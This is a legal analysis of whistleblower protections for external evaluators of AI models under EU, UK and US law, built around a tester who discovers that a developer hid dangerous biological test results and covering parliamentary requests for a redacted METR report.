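An external evaluator can report to a national authority designated by a member state or to a relevant EU body, and the directive treats both reports the same way. She does not have to tell the developer or her own employer first, whereas New York normally requires notice to a supervisor. National authorities may use or disclose trade secrets from a report only as needed to follow it up.

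Neither a US attorney general nor a British regulator is a designated authority, and a national parliament is unlikely to be one. The European Parliament is an EU institution, but a tester would have trouble showing that it is a "relevant" one, because it does not enforce the AI Act.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate the model itself and fine a company that gives it misleading answers. The 2026 amendments added powers over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. The office can now order a company to preserve documents and give access to its systems, and it can inspect business premises in the EU. A US developer probably keeps most of its test records in California, where the office cannot carry out inspections,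 so a copy held by a tester or her organisation could be important evidence.

Much depends on whether the AI Office acts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Act gives citizens no right to sue, which leaves enforcement almost entirely to the office and national market surveillance authorities. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that outside evaluators still need enforceable rights to inspect models, contest findings and get answers from the supervising authority. If a whistleblower hears after three months that the office has closed her case, the directive gives her no way to make it reconsider, though she may be able to go public.

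### When a tester may go public

Unlike the California and New York laws, the directive sometimes protects a person who tells the public. Article 15 protects her if she first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.

She may also go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it risks irreversible damage. She may also do so if reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation, or if they are unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

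A model that helps with biological weapons clearly risks irreversible damage. Whether the danger is imminent depends partly on when the developer plans to release the model. If the release is next week, a tester can hardly wait three months for feedback. If it is six months away, a court may ask why she did not report to the AI Office first. She should probably report there in either case, since doing so takes little time and makes a later public disclosure easier to defend. Koivula and Koch warn that member states have implemented the directive's rules on public disclosure differently, often allowing it only as a last resort.

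Even when a person may go public, the directive protects a disclosure only if she reasonably believes it is necessary for revealing the breach. A tester could tell a newspaper that the developer's safety report is false and that its own evaluator found that the model gave expert-level help with biological weapons. She would not need to publish the instructions the model gave, and a court would be unlikely to protect her if she did.

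### Retaliation by the developer

Article 19 of the directive prohibits "any form of retaliation" against the people the directive covers. Unlike California's section 1102.5, it is not limited to retaliation by employers, so neither the developer nor the tester's own organisation may punish her for her report.

The article lists examples, and several of them fit external evaluators well:

- early termination or cancellation of a contract for goods or services
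- loss of business or income, and harm to a person's reputation
- blacklisting through a formal or informal agreement across an industry
- dismissal, demotion or a bad reference

Withdrawal of access to a model is not on the list. It should still count, because the directive defines retaliation as any act or omission in a work-related context that causes unjustified detriment to the whistleblower. A tester who can no longer do her job has suffered a detriment even if her salary continues.

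A developer could also wait for the agreement to run out. Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI, for example, lasts four months. The list mentions failure to renew a temporary employment contract, but for service contracts it mentions only early termination and cancellation. An evaluator might argue that non-renewal was an omission that made it lose business. Its case would be stronger if the developer had renewed similar agreements with all its other evaluators.

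The burden of proof strongly favours the tester. Once she shows that she reported and suffered a detriment, the court must presume that the detriment was retaliation unless whoever caused it proves that it was based on duly justified grounds. Under SB 53, she would also have to show that her report contributed to the detriment.

Her organisation may not benefit from this presumption. Article 21 applies it to a detriment "suffered by the reporting person", and an evaluation nonprofit is not a reporting person. If the developer ends the nonprofit's access and cites a change in its testing plans, the nonprofit might have to prove that the decision was connected to the report. It still has a claim, which it would not have in New York.

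Member states must provide full compensation, temporary relief while a case is pending, and penalties for retaliating or trying to hinder a report. Each sets its own amounts, so the deterrent will be stronger in some countries than in others. A whistleblower should also have access to free, independent advice, which matters to a freelancer with no legal department.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

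Under Article 21, a whistleblower who reports in accordance with the directive has not breached any restriction on disclosing information and incurs no liability "of any kind" for the report. She can ask a court to dismiss a claim for breach of secrecy, disclosure of trade secrets, defamation or breach of copyright. She must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach she reported.

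Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's warning that people who broke confidentiality agreements to report AI Act breaches would have no legal protection from retaliation until August 2026.

Article 24 requires member states to ensure that no agreement, policy or condition of employment, including an agreement to settle disputes by private arbitration, can waive or limit these rights. Reports to the AI Office can therefore be lawful even if an evaluator's confidentiality agreement makes no exception for them. An exception would still be useful, because evaluators are more likely to act on a right that they can read in their own contract. A developer that threatens to sue anyone who contacts a regulator might face a penalty for hindering reports.

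The immunity does not override the protection of classified information or of lawyers' confidential communications with clients, and it does not cover a separate crime committed to obtain the reported information. A tester who uses the access the developer gave her commits no such crime, but one who breaks into an executive's email to prove that he knew about the result might.

The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive supports the tester in two ways. It treats disclosing a trade secret as lawful where EU or national law allows the disclosure, as the whistleblower directive does for qualifying reports. The Trade Secrets Directive also requires courts to reject a trade secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, provided that she acted to protect the general public interest.

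"Misconduct" and "wrongdoing" cover more than breaches of the AI Act. If a court decided that the developer's false report broke no EU law within the whistleblower directive's scope, the tester could still argue that lying about a biological danger was misconduct. That exception would then give her a defence to the trade secret claim but not to a claim for breach of contract, and she would have no remedy if her organisation dismissed her.

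### If the evaluator were in Berlin

Suppose the nonprofit in the worked example is in Berlin and employs the tester under German law, and the developer plans to release the model in the EU. She could report to the AI Office that the developer is about to release a model with a serious, unaddressed biological risk and has probably left her results out of its documentation. She could attach the results. Germany's Federal Office of Justice also hosts an external reporting office, which can forward information to the responsible authority.

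If German law gives full effect to the directive, the nonprofit could not lawfully dismiss her for the report, and the developer could not lawfully cut off her access because of it. The nonprofit could claim for its own losses. If the developer had only published a false statement about a model it had made safe, she would find it harder to identify a breach, but she would need only reasonable grounds to believe there was one.

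The agreement between the nonprofit and the developer may require disputes to be decided under California law in California courts. A German court should not let such a clause remove rights that cannot be waived under the directive. But the directive does not bind a court in San Francisco. If the developer sued there, the tester would have to persuade an American judge to take European law into account or find a defence in US law. She might also struggle to collect compensation from a developer with no assets in Europe, although the largest US developers have offices there.

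The freelance biologist would be in an equally good position in Berlin. The directive covers her directly as a self-employed person, and it expressly addresses both the cancellation of her contract and a lawsuit over her confidentiality agreement. She is more exposed than the employed tester to a suit in California because she signed the developer's agreement herself.

### The Berkeley tester and the AI Office

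The directive contains no rule on where a whistleblower must live or work. Koivula and Koch think EU law must govern the professional relationship. In their account, a person based in the EU is covered even if she has a non-EU contract, and a person based elsewhere is covered if she has an EU employment contract. Citizenship makes no difference. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, mentions only people whose contracts are under EU law. Someone who works in Paris under a California contract is therefore covered in the first description but not mentioned in the second, and she would be unwise to assume that she is protected.

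Neither description covers the Berkeley tester, who works in California under a US contract. She can still use the AI Office's channel. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says that a California-based employee may do so but will not receive EU protection from retaliation. The AI Office would have good reason to read her report, since the AI Act binds the developer once it places the model on the EU market.

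If the nonprofit found out and dismissed her, she would have to rely on California's section 1102.5, which may not cover reports to a foreign regulator. A breach of the AI Act alone would not be enough under that section, so her disclosure to Brussels should mention that the false safety report may also violate SB 53. The US immunity for trade secrets would not help her, because it covers confidential reports to federal, state and local officials but not to foreign ones.

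If the nonprofit has an employee in Europe who worked on the same evaluation, that colleague could report what she learned through her own work, and the directive would protect her. It would be riskier for the Berkeley tester to give the colleague results only so that she could report them, because the tester might then breach her own duty of confidentiality under California law. The directive also protects people who help a whistleblower in a work-related context, but a tester with a US employer and a US contract would have the same difficulty claiming that protection as if she had reported the developer herself.

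## The United Kingdom: the Public Interest Disclosure Act and Parliament's request for METR's full report

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's November 2026 report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. On November 27 the company received a letter from Liam Byrne, an MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in the House of Commons, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. He asked for the unredacted report, or for the missing material in some other form, and for the basis of each redaction.

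Anthropic refused on December 4. In the letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the company's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), wrote that all the redactions removed confidential information that was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. White did not call the information a trade secret, which is a narrower legal category.

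Byrne (2026) replied that day, under the same title. He accepted that commercial sensitivity might justify withholding the material from the public, but argued that it did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Sharing the report this way answers most of Anthropic's stated objection, since rival developers would learn nothing from a document that only the committee had read. Anthropic would still have to trust the committee not to leak the report or decide later to publish it.

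Neither letter mentions a request to METR, which wrote the full report. Sending the report to Byrne without Anthropic's consent would probably have breached METR's agreement, because the redaction terms METR has described make no exception for legislatures.

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, Britain's general whistleblower law, might protect an evaluator who handed over such material anyway. Parliamentary privilege might also protect them, because it stops British courts from penalising people for the evidence they give to Parliament.

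### Workers, and people supplied by someone else

The 1998 Act added sections, beginning with 43A, to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. They protect "workers", who include employees and people who contract to do work personally for someone who is not a client or customer of their own business. LITRG, a British group that advises people on low incomes, lists whistleblowing protection among workers' rights and warns that worker status can be a problem.

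An employed tester is plainly a worker of her own organisation, but that status gives her no claim against the developer. Section 43K might give her one. It extends the definition of "worker" to someone whom a third party introduces or supplies to do work for another business, provided that she did not substantially set the terms of the engagement herself. Her "employer" then includes whoever substantially set those terms.

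More than one business can meet that description. In *McTigue v University Hospital Bristol NHS Foundation Trust*, an agency employed a woman and sent her to work at a hospital trust. An employment judge threw out her whistleblowing claim against the trust because he did not consider her its worker. Simler held that if the agency and the trust had both substantially determined her terms, both were her employers for this purpose.

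Courts have also read section 43K generously. *Keppel Seghers UK Ltd v Hinds* concerned a health and safety consultant who worked through his own company and an agency. The Employment Appeal Tribunal said that Parliament wrote the section to protect people who make disclosures, and that judges should interpret it to provide protection where they properly can.

A tester embedded at a developer's London office could rely on both decisions. The developer decides which systems she may open, where she sits and what she must keep secret, and she could argue that these are terms on which it engaged her. The developer would reply that she works for her own organisation, which sets her pay, hours and research questions. That reply is fairly strong because, unlike an agency nurse, who does the hospital's work, an evaluator assesses the developer, and her organisation advertises its independence. Consulting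 firm staff sent to attack models at a developer's direction would have a better case than METR's staff. A tester who uses a model remotely from her own organisation's office has hardly any case.

Section 43K also covers some people who contract directly with a business and work at a place it doesn't control, even if they may send someone else to do the work. That helps a freelance biologist who tests from home or a university laboratory. But the developer still must not be a customer of her own business, and someone with a consultancy, several clients and her own insurance may well fail that condition.

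### Dangers, breaches and concealment

A worker's report can qualify for protection if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of six things:

- a crime
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of information about any of the above

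The Act covers wrongdoing by anyone, so an employed tester may report the developer, which is difficult under New York's section 740. The tester may also report a danger that breaks no law, which the EU directive does not cover. The failure can happen in Britain or abroad, and any country's law can apply to it. A tester in London could therefore disclose a false safety report as a breach of California's SB 53.

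The worked example fits this list very well. Expert-level help with a biological weapon endangers people's safety, and a developer that has the results but publicly denies them is concealing information about that danger. The tester would not need to identify exactly which legal duty the developer had broken.

The redacted METR evidence fits the Act's categories much less well. According to Faisal, the missing material included indicators of progress in algorithms, analyses of what might constrain development and projections of future models' results. A METR employee might argue that faster AI research endangers people, but she would have to connect particular figures about one company's progress to a likely danger to someone. METR's low estimate of the catastrophic risks would not help her. She also could not rely on concealment alone, because the Act covers it only where the hidden information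 tends to show something in one of the other five categories. A whistleblower may therefore have no protected right to give Parliament evidence, even when Parliament has an excellent reason to want it.

A report does not qualify for protection if the worker commits an offence by making it. This could exclude many leaks of official information by staff of the UK AI Security Institute. It could also exclude a report in which a private tester sends out usable instructions for a weapon. It would be safer for the tester to describe what the model can do without attaching its answers.

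### Whom a worker may tell

The Act asks more of a worker the further her report travels. In every case she must meet the conditions above, and the *Employment Rights Act 1996* adds the following:

| Recipient | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| Her employer, or another person mainly responsible for the problem | None |
| A lawyer | She is obtaining legal advice |
| A regulator on an official list | She reasonably believes that the matter is one for which the regulator is listed, and that her information and allegations are substantially true |
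| Anyone else | She reasonably believes the report is substantially true, does not act for personal gain, and has already reported the matter or has a listed reason for not doing so; telling this recipient is reasonable |
| Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious | As above, except that she needs neither an earlier report nor a reason for skipping it |

The top row shows that an evaluator may report to "management" at either her employer or the developer. She has more reason to tell her employer, because an earlier report to her employer or to a listed regulator counts towards the right to disclose more widely, while one sent only to the developer may not.

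The list of regulators is less helpful for AI. It names bodies such as the Information Commissioner, for data protection, and the Health and Safety Executive, for certain work-related dangers. No regulator is listed for the safety of frontier models, because Parliament has not made any regulator responsible for it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body co-ordinates them. A tester could argue that a biological danger created by a developer's staff falls within the Health and Safety Executive's listed subjects, but she might reasonably doubt that its inspectors were the right people to assess her results.

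The AI Security Institute would understand them better. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises its expertise but points out that it is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Section 43F does not require a listed person to be a regulator, so the government could add the institute by order, without a new Act. Until it does, a tester who writes to the institute has to meet the stricter conditions for telling "anyone else".

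Members of the House of Commons are on the list, but only for matters that another listed body also covers. Byrne's role under the Act is therefore no wider than the regulators', at least when he receives a report as an individual MP.

If no listed recipient fits, a tribunal must decide whether the worker's choice was reasonable. It looks in particular at who received the report, how serious the failure is, whether it is likely to continue, and what the employer or regulator did about any earlier report. It must also consider whether the disclosure breached a duty of confidentiality the employer owed to someone else. An evaluation organisation owes the developer such a duty, so a breach would count against the tester, but it would not decide the case. The tribunal may give it little weight if the developer was using secrecy to hide a danger.

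The route for exceptionally serious failures does not list that duty as a factor, although a tribunal may still consider all the circumstances. The tribunal must pay particular attention to who received the disclosure. Concealed help with a biological weapon is a strong candidate for this route. A confidential report to the AI Security Institute would be much easier to defend than a newspaper interview, but the Act could protect either. It could also protect a report to the EU's AI Office or California's attorney general, since "anyone else" is not limited to British recipients.

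### Why section 43J may not reach the developer's contract

Section 43J voids any term that purports to stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024) states that the section applies to "any agreement between a worker and his employer". This includes settlements signed when someone leaves a job, as well as employment contracts.

The Public Interest Disclosure Act prevents an evaluation organisation from enforcing a secrecy clause against its own employee for making a protected report. The organisation's agreement with the developer can remain valid, even if it requires the organisation to keep its staff quiet, because neither party is the other's worker. The developer could then sue the organisation over an employee's protected report.

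If the developer complained that the organisation had failed to discipline her, the organisation could answer that disciplining her would have been unlawful. If the agreement simply made it liable for every leak, the organisation would have to persuade a court that enforcing that promise was against the public interest. It may well succeed where the developer has concealed a danger to life, but it could not rely on section 43J.

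The developer is a visiting tester's employer only if section 43K makes it one. If she signs the developer's confidentiality agreement, whether it binds her could therefore depend on who set the terms of her engagement, and she can hardly be sure of that before she reports.

Irish law avoids the difficulty because the Irish Statute Book's *No contracting-out of protections* voids any provision in "an agreement" that purports to prohibit or restrict protected disclosures, whoever the parties are. Parliament could do the same by removing a few words from section 43J.

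The UK's latest reform of confidentiality agreements will void those that prevent workers from making allegations about harassment or discrimination, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. It is due to take effect in 2027 and won't apply to existing agreements. Chadwick (2026), an employment lawyer, reported in August that the government had finished consulting on the detailed rules. The reform would help an evaluator who suffered harassment at a developer's office, but it would not release her from a promise to keep quiet about a dangerous model.

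Section 43J also deals only with agreements, but English law lets the owner of confidential information sue someone who received it knowing it was confidential, even if the recipient signed nothing. A defendant can argue that the public interest justified the disclosure. In 1984, in *Lion Laboratories v Evans*, the Court of Appeal let a newspaper use internal documents, taken by two former employees, that cast doubt on a breath-testing machine the police relied on. The court did not require proof that the manufacturer had done anything wrong. That precedent fits the case of a tester with hidden safety results fairly well, but she would still have to defend a lawsuit whose outcome depends on how a judge weighs the interests.

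### Giving evidence to a parliamentary committee

Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 forbids courts to question proceedings in Parliament. A witness's evidence to a select committee is part of those proceedings, so a developer cannot successfully sue her over it in a British court, whether for breach of contract, breach of confidence or defamation. This immunity from liability applies even if she is not a worker and her evidence shows no wrongdoing. An evaluator who gave Byrne's committee the redacted METR material as formal evidence would be much better protected in Britain than one who relied on the Public Interest Disclosure Act.

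The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that its inquiry opened on October 13 with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explaining the safety concerns that led them to leave. Unlike a serving evaluator, these witnesses no longer had a job at the developer to lose.

She also has some protection from reprisals. The House can treat punishing a witness as a contempt, and the Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892 makes it a crime to punish or threaten a witness for evidence given to a parliamentary committee, unless the witness gave it in bad faith. A court can also order the offender to compensate the witness. These rules apply to anyone who punishes her, including a developer that does not employ her. But prosecutors almost never use the 1892 Act, and a developer that simply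 let an evaluation contract expire would be very hard to convict.

Privilege covers the committee's proceedings, so it may not cover a document or letter that a tester sends privately to an MP, even one who sits on the committee. The committee also does not have to accept everything people send it. A tester would do better to contact the committee's clerk first, without disclosing anything confidential, and ask whether the committee wants her evidence and will take it in private. If she later repeats that evidence to a reporter, Article 9 does not protect what she tells the reporter.

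A formal order would help her organisation too. Commons committees can send for people, papers and records, but Byrne has so far only made requests. Depending on its wording, the usual contractual exception for legal demands might cover an order from the committee, but it is unlikely to cover a request, which the recipient is free to refuse, as Anthropic did. Even an order would be hard to enforce against a determined company, since the House last fined anyone in 1666.

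### People and documents abroad

A committee cannot compel a witness who stays outside the United Kingdom, or send officials to San Francisco to collect papers. It can summon White, who runs Anthropic's British business, but White may not have the unredacted report. *Guardrails for growth* acknowledges that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models outside UK jurisdiction.

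Privilege has the same geographical limit. An American court does not have to accept Article 9 as a defence, so a METR employee who testified by video from California could still be sued there under a Californian contract. Testifying in person in London might not prevent this.

In November 2018 another Commons committee used its power to demand documents to obtain internal Facebook papers that a California court had sealed. Ted Kramer, founder of the American software company Six4Three, had access to the papers because his company had obtained them in a lawsuit. When the committee learned he was in London, it ordered him to produce them, and he complied after Parliament's serjeant-at-arms came to his hotel. The committee published many of them the following month. Facebook could not stop the committee, but Kramer and his lawyers still had to answer to the California court.

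The episode also gives Anthropic a decent reason to be cautious about sharing a confidential copy. A committee decides whether to publish the evidence it receives, and in 2018 the committee published despite a foreign court's order. Byrne could reduce that worry by having a few members read the report at Anthropic's offices, but they would then have to judge a technical document without a copy to show experts.

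### A tester employed in London

Suppose the evaluation nonprofit is in London and employs the tester there, while the developer is still American. She has told her managers that the developer's safety report is false, and the developer has refused to correct it. Her disclosure to the nonprofit is already protected. She could now go to the AI Security Institute, relying on that earlier disclosure or on the exceptional seriousness of the danger. She could also offer evidence to Byrne's committee or go to a journalist, though going to a journalist would be risky while a competent public body is available.

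If the nonprofit dismissed her for a protected report, she could bring a claim in an employment tribunal. Compensation for such a dismissal has no cap, and an employee can ask within seven days for an order that keeps her pay going until the case ends. LexisNexis notes that the law also covers lesser reprisals, such as refusing a promotion or a pay rise.

She is more exposed if the developer retaliates first. It can cut off the nonprofit's access without breaching the whistleblower law, unless section 43K makes it her employer, and the nonprofit has no claim of its own. If the nonprofit then makes her redundant for lack of work, her claim succeeds only if her disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal. As in California, the nonprofit could blame the lost contract, and a tribunal might agree. The EU directive would let her pursue the developer directly for cutting off access, but the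 United Kingdom left the EU before member states had to apply it.

A freelance biologist in London may be better protected against the developer than the employed tester is. If she counts as a worker, the developer is her employer and may not cancel her contract because she made a protected report. Section 43J also voids her confidentiality agreement to the extent that it forbids such a report. If the developer is only a customer of her consultancy, she has neither protection and must rely on the public interest defence or on giving evidence to Parliament. Someone who attacks a model only in the hope of winning a prize would struggle to show that she was a worker.

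Without a new Act, the government could extend the definition of "worker" to anyone who tests AI models under an agreement with their developer, because section 43K lets the Secretary of State add categories of individual by order. Parliament would probably have to change the statute to make the developer answerable for retaliation against another organisation's employees, or to make its contract with that organisation void. On November 18, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named insufficient protection for whistleblowers as one of ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules. But Byrne said in October that officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when it would act on AI safety.

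These British protections do little for the original Berkeley tester. She has no job in Britain to support a tribunal claim, and British privilege would not bind the California court where the developer or the nonprofit would sue her. If she wants to give evidence to a legislature, California's is safer, because section 1102.5 protects an employee's testimony at its hearings.

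## US securities and government-fraud law, including Anthropic's stock market listing

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI, but it has passed several that protect people who report that a company deceived its investors or cheated the government. AI developers raise a great deal of money from investors, and some sell models to federal agencies, so a false statement about a model's safety may be fraud. These laws cover outside workers more often than California's SB 53 does, partly because accountants and lawyers from outside firms had seen the fraud at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. However, they protect an external evaluator only if she reports deception, and a developer that says nothing about a dangerous model may not have deceived anyone.

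### Rule 21F-17 and confidentiality agreements

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the sale of shares and other investments in the United States. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it pays people for information that leads to successful enforcement, and the SEC (2011) adopted rules for these awards. Rule 21F-17, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids any person to "take any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation. This includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, unless the agreement is about the legal representation of a client.

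This wording does not require the person who impedes a report to employ the person making it. The developer and the Berkeley nonprofit made their agreement as organisations, but it obliges the nonprofit to keep its staff quiet, and each staff member is an individual. If an employee contacts the SEC first, the rule also lets SEC staff talk to her without asking her organisation's lawyers for consent.

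The best evidence that the rule covers non-employees is a case about a bank's clients. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), J.P. Morgan Securities regularly asked retail clients to sign a confidential release if it had paid them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The release let clients answer the SEC's questions but did not let them approach the SEC voluntarily. The firm paid $18 million without admitting or denying the findings. Bloomberg Tax's *JPMorgan's 'Eye-Opening' Penalty Signals SEC Whistleblower Focus* (2024) called the penalty the largest of its kind and the case one of the first about agreements with customers.

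If an evaluator's agreement makes only the usual exception for legal demands, it has the same defect, and the SEC could argue that it breaks the rule.

The SEC has also enforced the rule against a private company. It fined Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska, $225,000 for requiring some departing employees to give up their right to whistleblower awards (SEC, 2023). An AI developer that has not gone public therefore cannot assume it is exempt.

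A company can break the rule without threatening anyone. In the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), about 148 departing employees had waived their right to whistleblower awards in exchange for severance pay. The SEC knew of no case in which Foot Locker had enforced the waiver or an employee had stayed silent because of it, but it still found a violation and imposed a $148,000 penalty. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), a commentary by two securities lawyers who expect more such cases, notes that this was the first under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins.

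Regulatory Oversight also notes that companies have settled all of these cases, so no court has decided whether the contested clauses impede whistleblowers. Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, questions how broadly "no person" can apply. A developer that sells shares, even privately, has an obvious connection to securities law. The case for applying the rule is weaker for an evaluation nonprofit that has never sold a share but threatens to enforce a secrecy clause against its own employee.

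The rule is also limited to communication with the SEC, so it wouldn't stop a developer from suing over a report to California's Attorney General. Only the SEC can enforce it, and the tester can't claim damages under it, so she would have to rely on a different law if she lost her job.

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024 whistleblowers sent the SEC a letter asking it to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its employees. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses, which forbade criticism of the company, had no exemption for disclosures to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office gave the letter to the press, said the agreements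 seemed to have a chilling effect on whistleblowers. Grassley (2024) then asked OpenAI to tell him by August 15 whether it had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed them to.

The SEC appears never to have announced an outcome on the OpenAI complaint. If Foot Locker was the first Rule 21F-17 case under Atkins, who took office in April 2025, the SEC brought none against OpenAI in the year before May 2026. The SEC often closes investigations without announcing it, so the lack of a case does not show that it found the agreements lawful. The complaint also concerned employees, so even a ruling against OpenAI would not have decided whether its agreements with outside testers were lawful.

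### Sarbanes-Oxley and *Lawson v. FMR*

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 in response to Enron, lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation. Whistleblower Network News' *No SOX protection for contractors' employees, First Circuit majority says* quotes the Act's central provision, section 1514A. The section applies to companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file reports there, and to their officers, employees, contractors, subcontractors and agents. They may not dismiss, threaten or otherwise discriminate against "an employee" for reporting certain kinds of fraud, but the section does not specify whose employee that person must be.

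The Supreme Court answered that question in *Lawson v. FMR* in March 2014. *SOX whistleblower provision extends to public company's private contractors* (Hamilton and Waltemath, 2014) describes the two people who sued. Jackie Lawson, a senior director of finance, had worked for FMR for 14 years. She objected to accounting methods that she believed overstated the cost of running mutual funds, and said that reprisals then forced her out. Jonathan Zang, a portfolio manager, said that FMR fired him for pointing out errors in a draft SEC filing. FMR was a private company under contract to manage the funds, which were public companies with no employees.

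FMR argued that the Act protected only a public company's own employees. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision by six votes to three. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that dismissal and demotion are things an employer does to its own staff, so a ban on retaliation by contractors would achieve very little unless it protected the contractors' staff. FMR's reading would also have left anyone who reported fraud at a mutual fund without legal protection. Ginsburg added that fear of retaliation was the main reason employees of Enron's contractors had not spoken up. Kasner, Micheletti and colleagues (2014), in *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Protections*, report that FMR thought the Act mentioned contractors to deal with firms hired to punish whistleblowers. The Court found no sign that this problem existed in practice.

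Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling gave the Act a "stunning reach". *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Protections for Employees of Public Companies' Contractors and Subcontractors*, by Ho, Landy and colleagues, recounts her example of a babysitter whose employer works for a public company. If the babysitter reported that her employer's teenage son might have taken part in internet fraud, and the employer retaliated, she could sue under a law about corporate accounts. Ginsburg replied that the Labor Department had protected contractors' employees for almost ten years, and that FMR could not point to one such employee who had sued over something unrelated to shareholder fraud. An evaluator who tests a company's main product before its release resembles Enron's accountants much more than a babysitter.

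The majority mentioned some possible limits without adopting them. The Act might cover only contractors whose work lasts for a significant period, and only reports connected with their work for the public company. Ho and colleagues note that Justice Antonin Scalia, who otherwise agreed with the result, rejected the second limit, and that the Court did not decide whether the Act protects individual freelancers.

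Lower courts have been stricter, as in two rulings discussed in the National Law Review. In *Gibney* (2014), a consultant told his supervisor that their firm was overbilling Merck, a publicly traded drug company. He lost because the court thought the Act covered only fraud committed by a public company, and Merck was the alleged victim. In *Anthony* (2015), an employee of a financial firm reported that its representatives were selling products without proper registration. She lost because the misconduct was her own employer's and had nothing to do with services to a public company. According to the commentary, both limits are too broad, since fraud against a public company also costs its shareholders money.

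These limits should not hurt a tester who reports that the developer itself lied about the results of her tests. But the judge in *Anthony* also wrote that a protected contractor's employee is "functionally acting as an employee of a public company". A developer could quote that line against an evaluator whose organisation stresses that it does not work for the companies it examines.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

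Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, so section 1514A now applies to Anthropic and its contractors. If an evaluation organisation counts as Anthropic's contractor, it may not punish an employee for reporting that Anthropic deceived its shareholders, and the employee can sue the organisation if it does.

If Anthropic ended METR's access because a METR employee made a report to the SEC, the employee probably could not sue Anthropic. The facts would be very similar to those in *Moody v. American National Insurance Company*, which the Fifth Circuit decided in 2021. Robert Moody owned an insurance agency that sold a public company's policies. The company cancelled the agency's contract after he accused its officers and directors of breaking SEC rules. The court held that Moody had no claim because his employer was the agency, and the agency had not punished him.

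Regulations from OSHA, the Labor Department agency that receives these complaints, define an employee to include anyone "whose employment could be affected by" a public company or its contractor, which describes an embedded evaluator very well. The department's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* records a 2011 decision in which its review board relied on this definition to revive a claim by a woman whose employer was private. But in *Moody v. American National Insurance Company* (2020), a trial judge in the Southern District of Texas held that *Lawson* had not adopted the definition, and quoted the Supreme Court's statement that the Act contemplates a whistleblower who is "an employee of the retaliator". *Moody* is unpublished, has little weight as precedent and doesn't bind courts in California, but the Supreme Court's statement would be hard for METR's lawyers to get around.

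Even a claim against METR depends on whether METR is a contractor. It has agreements with Anthropic and does sustained work there, but it takes no money and chooses its own questions. A court might regard it as an inspector that Anthropic lets in rather than a firm that works for Anthropic. Accenture's staff have an easier case because their company has a commercial partnership with Anthropic. Accenture is also a listed company, so section 1514A already protected its employees from retaliation by Accenture before Anthropic went public. Anthropic's listing also made no difference to people who test models for Google DeepMind, Meta or Amazon, because Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company have been listed for years.

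The freelance biologist would have to persuade a court that the Act treats her as the developer's employee, because judges have mostly required an employment relationship. The Southern District of Texas found one exception, a 2017 recommendation in *Grimm v. Best Buy* that called an independent contractor an employee. The court noted that the recommendation barely explained why, and the claim failed for other reasons.

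US whistleblower laws are unlikely to cover an evaluator who works abroad. Oncidi (2024) reports in *Daramola v. Oracle Am., Inc* that a Canadian who worked in Canada for an Oracle subsidiary lost his claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and California's section 1102.5. The Department of Labor digest describes a similar result for a banker in Germany, even though managers in the United States may have taken part in dismissing him. Testers in London or Berlin would have to rely on local law.

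The Act protects reports to federal regulators or law enforcement, to Congress, and to the employee's supervisors. In a 2011 case about Boeing, Judge Silverman held that it does not protect leaks to the media. The Act does not mention state attorneys general or foreign regulators. An employee has 180 days after she learns of the retaliation to complain to the Department of Labor, and may go to a federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days of the complaint. She must show that her report contributed to the retaliation.

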